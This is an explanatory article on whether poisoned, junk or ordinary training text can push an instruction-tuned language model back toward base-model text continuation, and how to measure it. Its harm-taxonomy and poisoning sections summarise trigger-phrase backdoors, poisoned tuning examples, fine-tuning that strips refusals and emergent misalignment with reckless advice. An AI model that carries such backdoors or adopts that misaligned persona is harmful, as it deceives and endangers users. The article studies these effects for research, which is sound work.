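# Can poisoned training data push an instruction-tuned model back toward base-model behaviour?

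## What instruction tuning changes, and what losing it would look like

Instruction tuning trains a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. It comes after pre-training, a much longer stage in which the model learns from web pages, books and code. Attackers can add bad text to a model's training data, and careless developers can include it by accident. This could conceivably make the model go back to continuing text instead of answering requests. To recognise this and tell it apart from other kinds of harm, we need to know something about what instruction tuning changed.

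### From continuing text to answering

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. During pre-training, developers run real documents through the model and adjust its weights (the numbers that make it up) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity they reduce is the loss, which Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, likens to the model's surprise at the actual next token. For one document it is

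loss = − Σ log p(token *t* | all tokens before *t*)

where the sum runs over every token in the document. The text supplies its own right answers, so nobody has to label anything and the data can be enormous. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as a common range. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

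A model at this stage is a base model, and it continues whatever text it gets. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, uses the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might add the same question about Germany and then Italy, since such questions often appear in lists, while a tuned model answers that it is Paris. Real output can be messier. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a user asked the small base model Llama-3.2-1B for the capital of Germany. The model produced four multiple-choice options, all in the United States, and then an answer key that gave Columbus, Georgia. The user thought the model should have learned the capital. Perhaps it had, but pre-training rewards only plausible text, and a quiz is a plausible continuation of the question.

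Much larger models show the same difference in a milder form. Lambert compares two completions of "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush, but they continue differently. Llama 3.1 405B Base runs on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, while Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in a complete sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

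The tuning usually begins with supervised examples, that is, requests paired with good responses. The loss keeps its form, but developers commonly count it on the response alone:

loss = − Σ log p(response token *t* | request, response tokens before *t*)

The model therefore learns to produce answers but gets no practice at producing questions. Renduchintala (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, describes a variant that also counts the request tokens, and notes that this in effect treats instruction tuning as continued pre-training. Continued pre-training is further next-token training of an existing model on raw text (documents with no request-and-response structure). The two procedures use the same basic method but differ in the data, in which tokens count, and in settings such as the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the weights.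 For the open model OLMo 2, the learning rate was 30 times smaller in supervised tuning than in pre-training. Because the method is the same, a developer can train a tuned model on raw text again.

Instruction tuning can change a model's behaviour quickly. In an exercise from RLHF Book, the reader tunes a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on human-written examples and prints its replies every 50 training steps. At the start the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) claims that nothing about the model changes except that it becomes more likely to complete a question with an answer. That is a fair description of the supervised step, but it is too strong for current tuning, which can involve long runs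 of reinforcement learning.

Supervised examples teach a model how to respond, but not which of two acceptable responses people would prefer. For that, developers collect comparisons between pairs of responses and train a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from the supervised model, measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Many recipes also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Some writers use "instruction tuning" only for the supervised step, but a definition that covers all of these steps is more useful for asking whether an assistant's behaviour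 can be undone, because the steps together produce that behaviour.

The contrast between base and tuned models is less clear than it used to be. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of existing English and Czech texts. Base models continued the text, while tuned models tended to treat it as a problem to solve, by summarising it, grading it or answering questions they found in it, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to continue. They chose davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as their main base model because they could not rule out that more recent base models had trained on the output of other language models. A base model with chatbot transcripts in its training data may well answer the question about France. Reversion therefore has to mean movement back toward a model's *own* base,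 however that base behaves. The natural measure is a reversion fraction, which is how far the model has moved from its tuned score back toward its base score, as a share of the gap between the two.

### The chat template

A tuned model still continues text. Its continuation is an answer partly because of the chat template, a set of special markers that software adds to a conversation before the model receives it. The model receives a single sequence in which markers show where the user's turn begins and ends, followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Because the model was tuned on many thousands of sequences in this format, the most likely continuation after that last marker is a reply.

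Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, shows how heavily tuned models depend on these markers. Two models tuned from the same base, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a tuned model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. This looks exactly like reversion, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Anyone who reports that bad data has made an assistant revert to continuing text should first show that the template was present and correct.

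Base models have not been trained to take turns or follow instructions, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes. On one account, instruction tuning works by settling the model into a single character, the assistant persona, out of the many that pre-training made available.

### Four kinds of harm

Poisoned data is training text that someone plants to change a model's behaviour. Junk text is low-quality material, such as spam or clickbait, that nobody planted with intent. Either could in principle produce any of the outcomes below, which are easy to confuse because they all make an assistant worse. The examples are invented.

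| Outcome | Example | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion to text continuation | Asked for the capital of France, the model writes more quiz questions | Fluent prose and stored facts |
| Loss of refusals | The model answers "Paris", and now also writes the phishing email it used to decline | Answering, in the usual format and tone |
| Changed assistant persona | Asked for a way to save money, the model urges the user to gamble the rent | Answering, fluency, most knowledge |
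| General damage | The model replies with a string of random characters | Little or nothing |

Refusals are a poor marker of instruction tuning, because a model can lose them without moving any closer to continuing text as a base model does. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that customers can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training even by fine-tuning it on harmless, practical datasets. Two of those datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, consist of ordinary instructions and answers, which reinforce the model's habit of answering. In addition, some base models already refuse some harmful requests.

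A changed persona is subtler, because the model still responds in the form of a normal reply. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) defines as broad though uneven misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Somebody who talked to this model would find it ill-intentioned or reckless, but still able to hold a conversation.

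Gibberish is the easiest outcome to spot, unless an attacker hides it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted training documents in which a trigger phrase came before random tokens. The resulting models wrote normally until the phrase appeared and produced nonsense after it. Planted behaviour that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor. In principle a backdoor could also make a model continue text, as a base model does when it is given a news story and writes more of it. Random tokens are very different from that kind of output.

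Ordinary continued training on new documents can cause reversion proper without any attack, and engineers who do this have complained about it for years. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports that models struggled to keep to a question-and-answer format after several passes over raw documents, and mixes in 64 question-and-answer pairs to prevent this. *IKnow* (2025) addresses the same problem by turning the new documents into instructions and responses. Losing the format is weaker than a full return to the base model, but it points to that outcome rather than the other three.

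### Before, during or after tuning

Bad text can reach a model at three points, and they are not equally able to undo instruction tuning.

Most of the training text that outsiders can tamper with enters during pre-training, before instruction tuning. Anyone can publish a web page or edit Wikipedia, and developers scrape such pages by the billion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that these collections are too big to verify, whereas developers often check and curate their tuning data by hand. But poisoned pre-training text cannot undo instruction tuning, because the tuning hasn't happened yet. It changes the base model from which tuning starts. Some of its effects can survive clean tuning, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and it could conceivably make a model harder to tune. In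 either case, the poison has changed the base model, which is what one would compare the tuned model with to measure reversion.

Attackers can also poison the requests and responses used for tuning. Some early datasets included user-submitted examples, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that as few as 100 planted examples could make a model produce degenerate output across many tasks whenever a chosen phrase appeared. Developers also buy data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues say that less research has examined how feasible this is. Poison added during tuning counteracts the good examples the model is learning from at the same time, and at worst it keeps the tuning from working.

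Only text that a model is trained on after instruction tuning can reverse what the tuning changed. That text could come from the developer, a customer with access to a fine-tuning service, or anyone who has downloaded the weights of an open model. The developer might add it for an innocent reason, such as keeping the model up to date. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) studied how best to do this, using about two million recent news articles. They compared training the tuned model on the articles with training the base model on them and tuning it afterwards. The tuned model lost some of its ability to follow instructions as it was trained on more news, and the researchers advise developers to update the base model instead.

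That advice matches the usual order of work, and that order limits what an outside attacker can do. If someone filled the web with malicious text, existing assistants would stay as they are unless somebody trained them on it. The next generation of base models might take it in, but those models would then go through their own instruction tuning. The text would remove instruction tuning only if someone trained an already tuned model on it and then released the result without repairing it.

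### Where the poison pulls

Even text that arrives at the right moment does not necessarily push a model back to its base. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the patterns in the data, so training moves a model toward whatever it is training on. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) calls this a general expectation that holds regardless of what was done to the model earlier. In this simple picture, a tuned model ends up near its old base only if the new data resembles the pre-training data closely enough.

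Much poisoned data does not push a model back toward base-model behaviour. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) tuned small models on data in which they had reversed the characters of some answers. With a quarter of the answers reversed, the models wrote backwards almost every time, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero even after the researchers turned the replies the right way round. No base model writes backwards by default, so the models had learned the poisoned behaviour, and much more strongly than its one-quarter share of the data would suggest.

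Harmless data can do something similar, and the result is easier to mistake for reversion. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model SmolLM3-3B on short questions and answers about biomedical articles. Its score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count, dropped from 71% to 9%. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the original model wrote 155 words, while the fine-tuned one wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The fine-tuned model still treated the prompt as a request and answered it, but in the clipped style of its new training data, and the capital P broke the lowercase rule. Someone who saw only the IFEval score might well conclude that the instruction tuning had gone. Across three models and two subject areas, the typical reply to an IFEval prompt shrank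 from 190 words to 20, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than three points.

The poisoned data most likely to restore text continuation would therefore look like pre-training data, with varied raw documents and no chat markers or replies. The format of the documents matters more than whether they are malicious. Even a million hateful chatbot replies would still train a model to reply, whereas essays would train it to continue essays, whether or not they were hateful.

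However, raw text also has a disadvantage, because it trains the model's predictions outside the chat template, while users interact with the model inside it. A change in one setting affects the other only because both depend on the same weights. Shi and colleagues found evidence that this link is real but partial when they tried to protect models during fact training. They kept the models' predictions close to the original ones on a set of saved texts. IFEval scores fell by an average of 45 points without this protection, 14 points when the saved texts were generated freely without the template, and about 3 points when they were the model's own replies to instructions. If harm spreads between the two settings as protection did, a large amount of raw text could make a model return to simply continuing text outside the template while leaving much of its assistant behaviour intact inside it.

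## How reversion would be measured

To tell reversion from the other kinds of harm, we need to measure how much of the assistant's behaviour the model has lost and whether it now behaves like its own base model or like something else.

### A fraction and a distance

The reversion fraction measures how much has gone. For any score on which the tuned model and its base differ, it is

reversion fraction = (tuned − after) / (tuned − base)

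where "after" is the model's score once it has trained on the new text. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the score has returned to base level. Above 1, the model has overshot its base, and a negative value means that it has moved further from the base than tuning took it. The fraction also works for scores that tuning lowers, since the top and bottom then both change sign. But it needs a decent gap to work with. If the tuned and base scores are almost equal, a little noise can look like complete reversion.

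KL divergence shows where the model has ended up. For a model P and a reference model Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible output x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and it gets large when P often produces things that Q almost never would.

In an invented example, models A and B start as the same tuned model and are then trained on different bad text. When someone asks a question, each model can answer it, write another question or produce junk.

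| Model | Answer | Another question | Junk | Reversion fraction (answering) | KL divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Base | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

Both models have lost 0.52 of a possible 0.57 in their chance of answering, so both have a reversion fraction of 0.91. Their distances from the base are very different:

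A: 0.45 ln(0.45/0.40) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.55) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.05) ≈ 0.053 − 0.048 + 0 = 0.005

B: 0.45 ln(0.45/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.55) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.05) ≈ 0.053 − 0.120 + 1.151 = 1.08

Only model A has reverted. Model B produces junk half the time, which neither the base model nor the tuned model does, and it is now further from the base model than the tuned model was.

A real model's outputs are whole texts, too many to list. An experimenter can have the retrained model write a few thousand replies, compute the log-probability of each reply under both that model and the base, and average the difference. Measuring in both directions is useful because a model that *always* wrote another question would be only 0.60 nats from the base in the example above, despite having lost most of the base's variety. With the base as P and this model as Q, the divergence is infinite, because the base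 sometimes answers and this model never does.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) used a method that takes less compute and needs no generated text. It recorded the log-probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, a public collection of pre-training text. The KL divergence between two models is roughly half the variance, across passages, of the gap between their log-probabilities. Across 66 pairs, the median distance between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from was 0.40 bits per byte of text. Two copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point were about 0.1 apart, and models from different families were 2.2 apart. Storing a model's weights at 8-bit precision, a common way to save memory, moved it by 0.44, about as much as fine-tuning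 did. Anyone comparing a poisoned model with its base should therefore run both at the same precision. If a model became worse by the same amount on every passage, the method would show no change, because the gap would have no variance.

### What the usual tests can miss

IFEval, an obvious place to start, has 541 prompts with one to three checkable constraints each, according to *LIFT* (2026). Software can score it by prompt or by individual instruction, and strictly or loosely, which gives four scores. The untouched Llama 3 8B base model that Jindal and colleagues tested scored from 9% to 19%, depending on which score they used. Base models don't score zero, since a model can meet a minimum word count just by rambling. A reversion fraction has to use the same score throughout.

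*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that some of the test's cases are flawed, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. Part of a tuned model's score may therefore come from practice on this kind of constraint, and a model could lose that part while still answering every request. Reading the replies also helps, because short answers can greatly lower the score, as they did after the biomedical fine-tuning described earlier.

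An average also doesn't show on which prompts the results changed. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and separately those it got wrong before and right after, with a correction for lucky guesses. Similar counts would help distinguish reversion from other damage. If a model has reverted, its new failures should mostly be on prompts that its base model also fails. New failures on prompts that the base model passes would suggest damage instead.

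The same work shows how a test can accidentally hide reversion. Base models sometimes continued into the next question, so the researchers cut off the output once an answer appeared. This makes sense for testing knowledge, but it would remove the most obvious symptom of a return to text continuation.

Every measure needs at least two runs, one with the chat template and one without, since reversion may show up in only one of them. The tuned model also needs both runs before the new training, because without the template it may already write like a base model. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen models short openings such as "Actually," with no template. The models wrote stories, code and sermons. The Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, as a base model continuing a quiz would, although their tuning had not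 been undone. With the template, models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted.

**Self-description.** A model that stops calling itself an AI may not have lost its assistant persona, because removing the template also makes such statements less common. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models with their tuned versions on prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. Disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 53% of the tuned models' replies with the template and 36% without it, compared with 12% of the base models' replies. Removing the template therefore gives a reversion fraction of about 0.41 with no change to the weights. The tuned models claimed to have feelings in 1% of replies with the template and 15% without it, compared with 5.5% for the base models, which gives a fraction of about 3. Because formatting alone can push this measure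 so far past the base-model rate, it isn't much use for detecting a change in the model itself.

**Perplexity** is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 per word means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Tuning raises perplexity on ordinary documents. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) measured it on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and academic papers. It was 9.86 for the Llama 2 7B base model and 13.91 for the chat version, and 9.80 and 12.76 for two versions of OLMo 2 7B. Perplexity is useful for telling reversion from damage, because a reverted model should get better at predicting clean web text, while a damaged one should get worse.

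Any training on raw text teaches a model to predict raw text, so a tuned model's perplexity could fall back to base level while the model still answers every question inside the template. The test documents should at least be clean and absent from all the training sets. Otherwise, low perplexity could just mean that the model has learned the poison. Averages over a large collection also hide detail. Tjuatja and Neubig found that the chat models were better than their bases at predicting some kinds of dialogue, though worse overall.

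**Output diversity.** Base models usually spread their probability over many continuations, and tuning concentrates it on fewer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. Tuning cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and from as much as 12 to 1.2 at the start of a reply. Another measure is the number of distinct answers a model gives to the same question. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped the similar ones. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups per question, and the tuned version averaged 3.58.

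Despite these large gaps, diversity doesn't distinguish model A from model B in the worked example. Their probabilities are the same three numbers in a different order, so they have the same entropy. Both have a branching factor of 2.35, close to the base model's 2.33 and far from the tuned model's 1.17, so by diversity alone even the model that writes junk would count as fully reverted.

Context can also change the branching factor without any training. Yang and colleagues used a small tuned model to supply the next word whenever a large base model's prediction was uncertain. A few such words, mostly near the start, made the base model's output about as concentrated as a tuned model's. Inserting random tokens made the output of both base and tuned models less concentrated.

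The choice of task matters just as much. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) reports branching factors of 9.49 for the base version of Gemma-3-12B and 1.71 for the tuned version when the models completed sentences. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, they were 1.23 and 1.16, which is far too small a gap for a reversion fraction. Gemma's entropy summed over a whole story, instead of averaged per token, was 29% higher after tuning. This was partly because tuned models write for longer, while the base models often treated a story prompt as a short piece of text to finish.

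*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests diversity more specifically by asking models to choose at random, for example by giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. Tuned models tend to repeat one answer, and GPT-4o, asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, said 42 in 78% of calls. The researchers scored the mismatch between a model's answers and the requested odds from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo 2, the score rose at each stage of tuning, from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised examples, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training a Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, barely changed its score (0.203 before, 0.168 after), while instruction tuning raised the same base model's score to 0.540. So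 the score responds strongly to tuning and hardly at all to more raw text, at least when a base model is trained on that text. A measure of reversion needs this property, but a model that produced random junk could also stop repeating one answer.

**Repetition.** Base models are known for getting stuck in loops, but tuned models do it too. Kwon and Zou counted an output as degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the text. By this measure, 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Qwen models were degenerate without the template. Sampling settings also affect looping. Milička and colleagues had to exclude some models in Czech because they repeated one sentence or paragraph endlessly when the software always picked the most likely token. Either reversion or damage could increase looping after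 bad training, so looping alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Refusal rates vary too much among healthy models to distinguish tuned models from base models. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary tuned model, complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Developers can also build safety into the base model. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), teaching models to reflect on safety during pre-training cut the success rate of one attack on them from about 10% to 3% or 1%, before any supervised tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that base models already contain the internal signal that tuned models use to refuse, even where the base models don't refuse.

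### A decisive experiment

No single score is enough, but an experiment could combine several. It should start from a tuned model with a public base. OLMo 2 would suit because its developers released the base and a checkpoint from each tuning stage. The experimenters would train separate copies of the tuned model on clean web pages, junk text and malicious documents, keeping the number of tokens, document lengths, learning rate and number of passes the same. None of this text should contain chat markers. To separate the effect of the content from that of the format, they could train another copy on the malicious material rewritten as chatbot replies.

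Researchers should also train the *base* model on each kind of text, since new text changes it too. When Jindal and colleagues trained the Llama 3 base model on a billion tokens of news, its strict IFEval score rose only from 9.1% to 9.8%. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49% to 39% under strict scoring, but only from 50% to 47% under more lenient scoring. Without this control, researchers might attribute a similar fall in the tuned model to lost instruction tuning.

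Before using any poison, the experimenters could check their measures on models known to lie between the base and tuned models. Jang and colleagues made such models by adding to the base model only part of the weight change that tuning produced. Their mismatch score for Qwen2.5 rose from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it. Half the weight change needn't produce half the behaviour, but a score that doesn't move steadily as more of the change is added is a poor measure of reversion.

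The experimenters would then measure how far each retrained model was from the tuned model, the base model and the poison. KL divergence gives the first two distances. For the third, they could use the model's average loss on malicious documents kept out of training. This loss equals the entropy of the documents plus the KL divergence of the model from them. The entropy is unknown but the same for every model, so the difference in loss between two models equals the difference in their KL divergence from the poison.

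| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Clean, junk and malicious text all move the model toward its base by similar amounts | Raw text causes reversion, and malice adds nothing |
| Malicious text moves it toward the base clearly further than clean text does | Poison has a power of its own to undo tuning |
| Clean text moves it toward the base furthest | What counts is how closely the text resembles pre-training data |
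| Malicious text moves it toward the poison and no closer to the base | The model has learned the poison and has not reverted |
| It moves away from the tuned model, the base and the poison | General damage |
| It resembles the base without the template and the tuned model with it | Reversion that most users of a chatbot would never see |
| It stays close to the tuned model | The tuning withstood this amount of text |

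The result would be harder to classify if the poisoned assistant ended up far from the original base model but very close to a base model trained on the same poison. In that case, the effects of instruction tuning would have disappeared, and the remaining distance from the original base would reflect what any model would have learned from the poison. Without the retrained base for comparison, researchers would probably mistake this for a new kind of harm.

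### Bringing the behaviour back

A model that behaves just like its base may not have lost its instruction tuning permanently. The relearning test checks this by training the model on a few examples of the instruction-tuned behaviour and measuring how quickly that behaviour returns.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a clean version of this test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if they waited until the end of the new training to retrain it. The retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers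 to the held-out questions, so the model must have retained them. In a separate experiment, ten examples were enough to restore almost all of a chat model's lost safety behaviour.

The timing of tests also matters. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, also trained models on invented people. In some runs, recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model went on learning only new facts, and then slowly declined. The new training had at first pushed all the old memories in the same direction, which hid them but left the differences between them mostly intact. A single test during the collapse would have made the loss look permanent. Recalling facts isn't the same as following instructions, but for the same reason it would be sensible to test a poisoned assistant at several points in its training.

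Applied to reversion, the test would train a poisoned assistant on 10, 100 and then 1,000 ordinary requests with good answers, and check it on different kinds of request after each batch. The base model trained on the same poison needs the same test, because base models also learn quickly to answer requests. If the poisoned assistant needs ten examples and the base model needs a thousand, the poison had mostly hidden the original tuning, and a developer could repair the assistant with little data. If both need about the same number, little of the tuning was left to recover.

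## Theories that predict a pull back to pre-training

A relearning test can show whether a poisoned model has kept its instruction tuning, but not why poisoned data would push it toward base-model behaviour in particular. Some researchers think pre-training has a lasting pull on a model, so almost any further training moves it back toward its pre-trained behaviour. If so, poisoned data could cause reversion without resembling pre-training data. A simpler explanation is that models lose whatever their latest training doesn't reinforce.

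### The base model inside the formula

Reinforcement learning balances reward against the KL penalty described earlier. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the starting model and r(x) for the reward that a text x earns. Training tries to maximise

average of r(x) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets how much extra reward justifies moving a given distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

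π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective works out as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), and Z doesn't depend on π, so the best choice is the one that makes the KL divergence zero, which is π* itself. Tuning therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Without the penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best model would produce nothing but the highest-scoring text.

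The invented base model from the previous section can illustrate what happens as the reward term disappears. It answers a question with probability 0.40, writes another question with probability 0.55 and produces junk with probability 0.05. If an answer earns a reward of 1, anything else earns 0, and β = 0.25, then the probability of an answer is multiplied by exp(4), or about 54.6, and the other two are unchanged. This gives weights of 21.84, 0.55 and 0.05. After dividing each weight by their sum, the tuned model answers 97% of the time.

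| Reward remaining | Answer | Another question | Junk | Reversion fraction (answering) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.973 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.931 | 0.064 | 0.006 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.831 | 0.155 | 0.014 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.644 | 0.326 | 0.030 | 0.57 |
| 0% | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 1 |

If the reward is removed completely, the model is exactly the base model again. To do this, poison would have to cancel the reward for answering, and most poison doesn't. Suppose that training on junk leaves the reward unchanged and multiplies the weight of junk by exp(6), about 403. The model now answers with probability 0.51, produces junk with probability 0.47 and writes another question with probability 0.013. Like model B in the previous section, it has a high reversion fraction for answering (0.80) but hasn't reverted to base-model behaviour.

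The starting model is also usually the supervised model, so erasing the reward would bring back a model that still answers requests. The formula only describes where training leads while the penalty is applied. Someone who later trains the model on other text normally leaves the penalty out. Nothing in that training then compares the model with the starting model, so the formula gives no reason to expect a return to it. Even during tuning, the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests, since *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that it often changes little compared with stopping early.

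### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason to expect a pull back to pre-training. The paper won a best paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

The argument treats a language model as a way to compress text. A program can use the model's probabilities to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. The total code length is the model's loss on the text, measured in bits, so training a model to predict a dataset is the same as training it to compress that dataset.

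Ji and colleagues picture a dataset as a tree. Each text is a path along its branches, and each branch has a weight that shows how often texts follow it. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree, and a larger model can learn more layers. If a model trains on several datasets together, it learns an average of their branch weights, in proportion to each dataset's size. The largest dataset therefore has the most influence on what the model predicts.

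They then define *inverse alignment* and *elasticity*. Suppose someone aligns a model p₀ on one dataset to get p₁, then trains p₁ on a much smaller dataset. Inverse alignment occurs if the resulting model is within some small distance of p₀. A model shows elasticity if a simple procedure and a much smaller dataset are enough to cause inverse alignment. "Alignment" here covers any fine-tuning toward wanted behaviour, including ordinary instruction tuning. When p₀ is a base model, inverse alignment is a demanding standard because it requires almost complete reversion.

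The main theorem concerns a pre-training set D₁, a smaller alignment set D₂ and some new data D₃. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and l the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, the theorem states that

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, adding new data makes the model worse at compressing both older sets, and the damage to the alignment set grows about k times as fast.

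In practice k can be enormous. Some of the paper's experiments used TinyLlama, a small model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and then aligned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Assuming 200 tokens per example, 10,000 examples make 2 million tokens, so k is 1.5 million. If new data raised the model's loss on the pre-training set by a millionth of a bit per token, it would raise the loss on the alignment set by about 1.5 bits per token. Larger tuning sets make k smaller. Tuning on a billion tokens after pre-training on 15 trillion would give a k of 15,000.

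Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiffer one, which represents pre-training, hardly stretches.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even taken as stated, the theorem implies only that a model gets worse at predicting the alignment data and, much more slowly, at predicting the pre-training data. A model that started producing junk could meet both conditions, so the theorem doesn't imply a return to the base model. *Beyond Safe Data* nevertheless credits the theory with showing that fine-tuning makes aligned models "elastically revert" toward pre-training, and other recent work describes it in similar terms.

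The theorem also requires l to be much less than 1, so the new dataset must be far smaller than the alignment set. With 2 million tokens of alignment data, that might mean 200,000 tokens or fewer. The billion tokens of news that Jindal and colleagues used would be 500 times the alignment set, so poisoning on that scale is well outside what the theorem covers.

Another assumption is that the model trains on all three datasets together, but someone who poisons a finished assistant trains it only on the poisoned data. The trillions of pre-training tokens have shaped the weights, but they aren't in the new training mix, so it isn't obvious that their number still matters.

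There is also an error in the published proof. Let F₁ and F₂ be the quantities that the proof differentiates for the pre-training and alignment sets, on a scale where higher means better compression. When D₃ is very small, the paper's own expressions for them imply

k · dF₁/dl + dF₂/dl = 0

so the two derivatives can't both be positive. The proof arrives at two positive values because it simplifies a denominator by dropping a term, and for the pre-training set that changes the result by as much as the result itself. If the term goes back in, the factor of k survives but the directions differ. The model gets slightly worse at compressing the pre-training set and k times as much *better* at compressing the alignment set. This makes sense under the proof's assumptions, because D₃ is unrelated to either set and dilutes the one that dominates the mixture. The paper's definitions hide the problem.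 Its normalised compression rate is a constant minus the ordinary rate, so a higher value means better compression, but the text reads a rise as a loss.

The theorem therefore can't support the claim that pre-training pulls a model back, but the experiments don't depend on the proof and could still show that such a pull exists.

### Resistance and rebound

The experiments test for *resistance*, a pre-trained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and *rebound*, an aligned model's tendency to return to its pre-training distribution. Rebound should be stronger the more alignment training the model has had.

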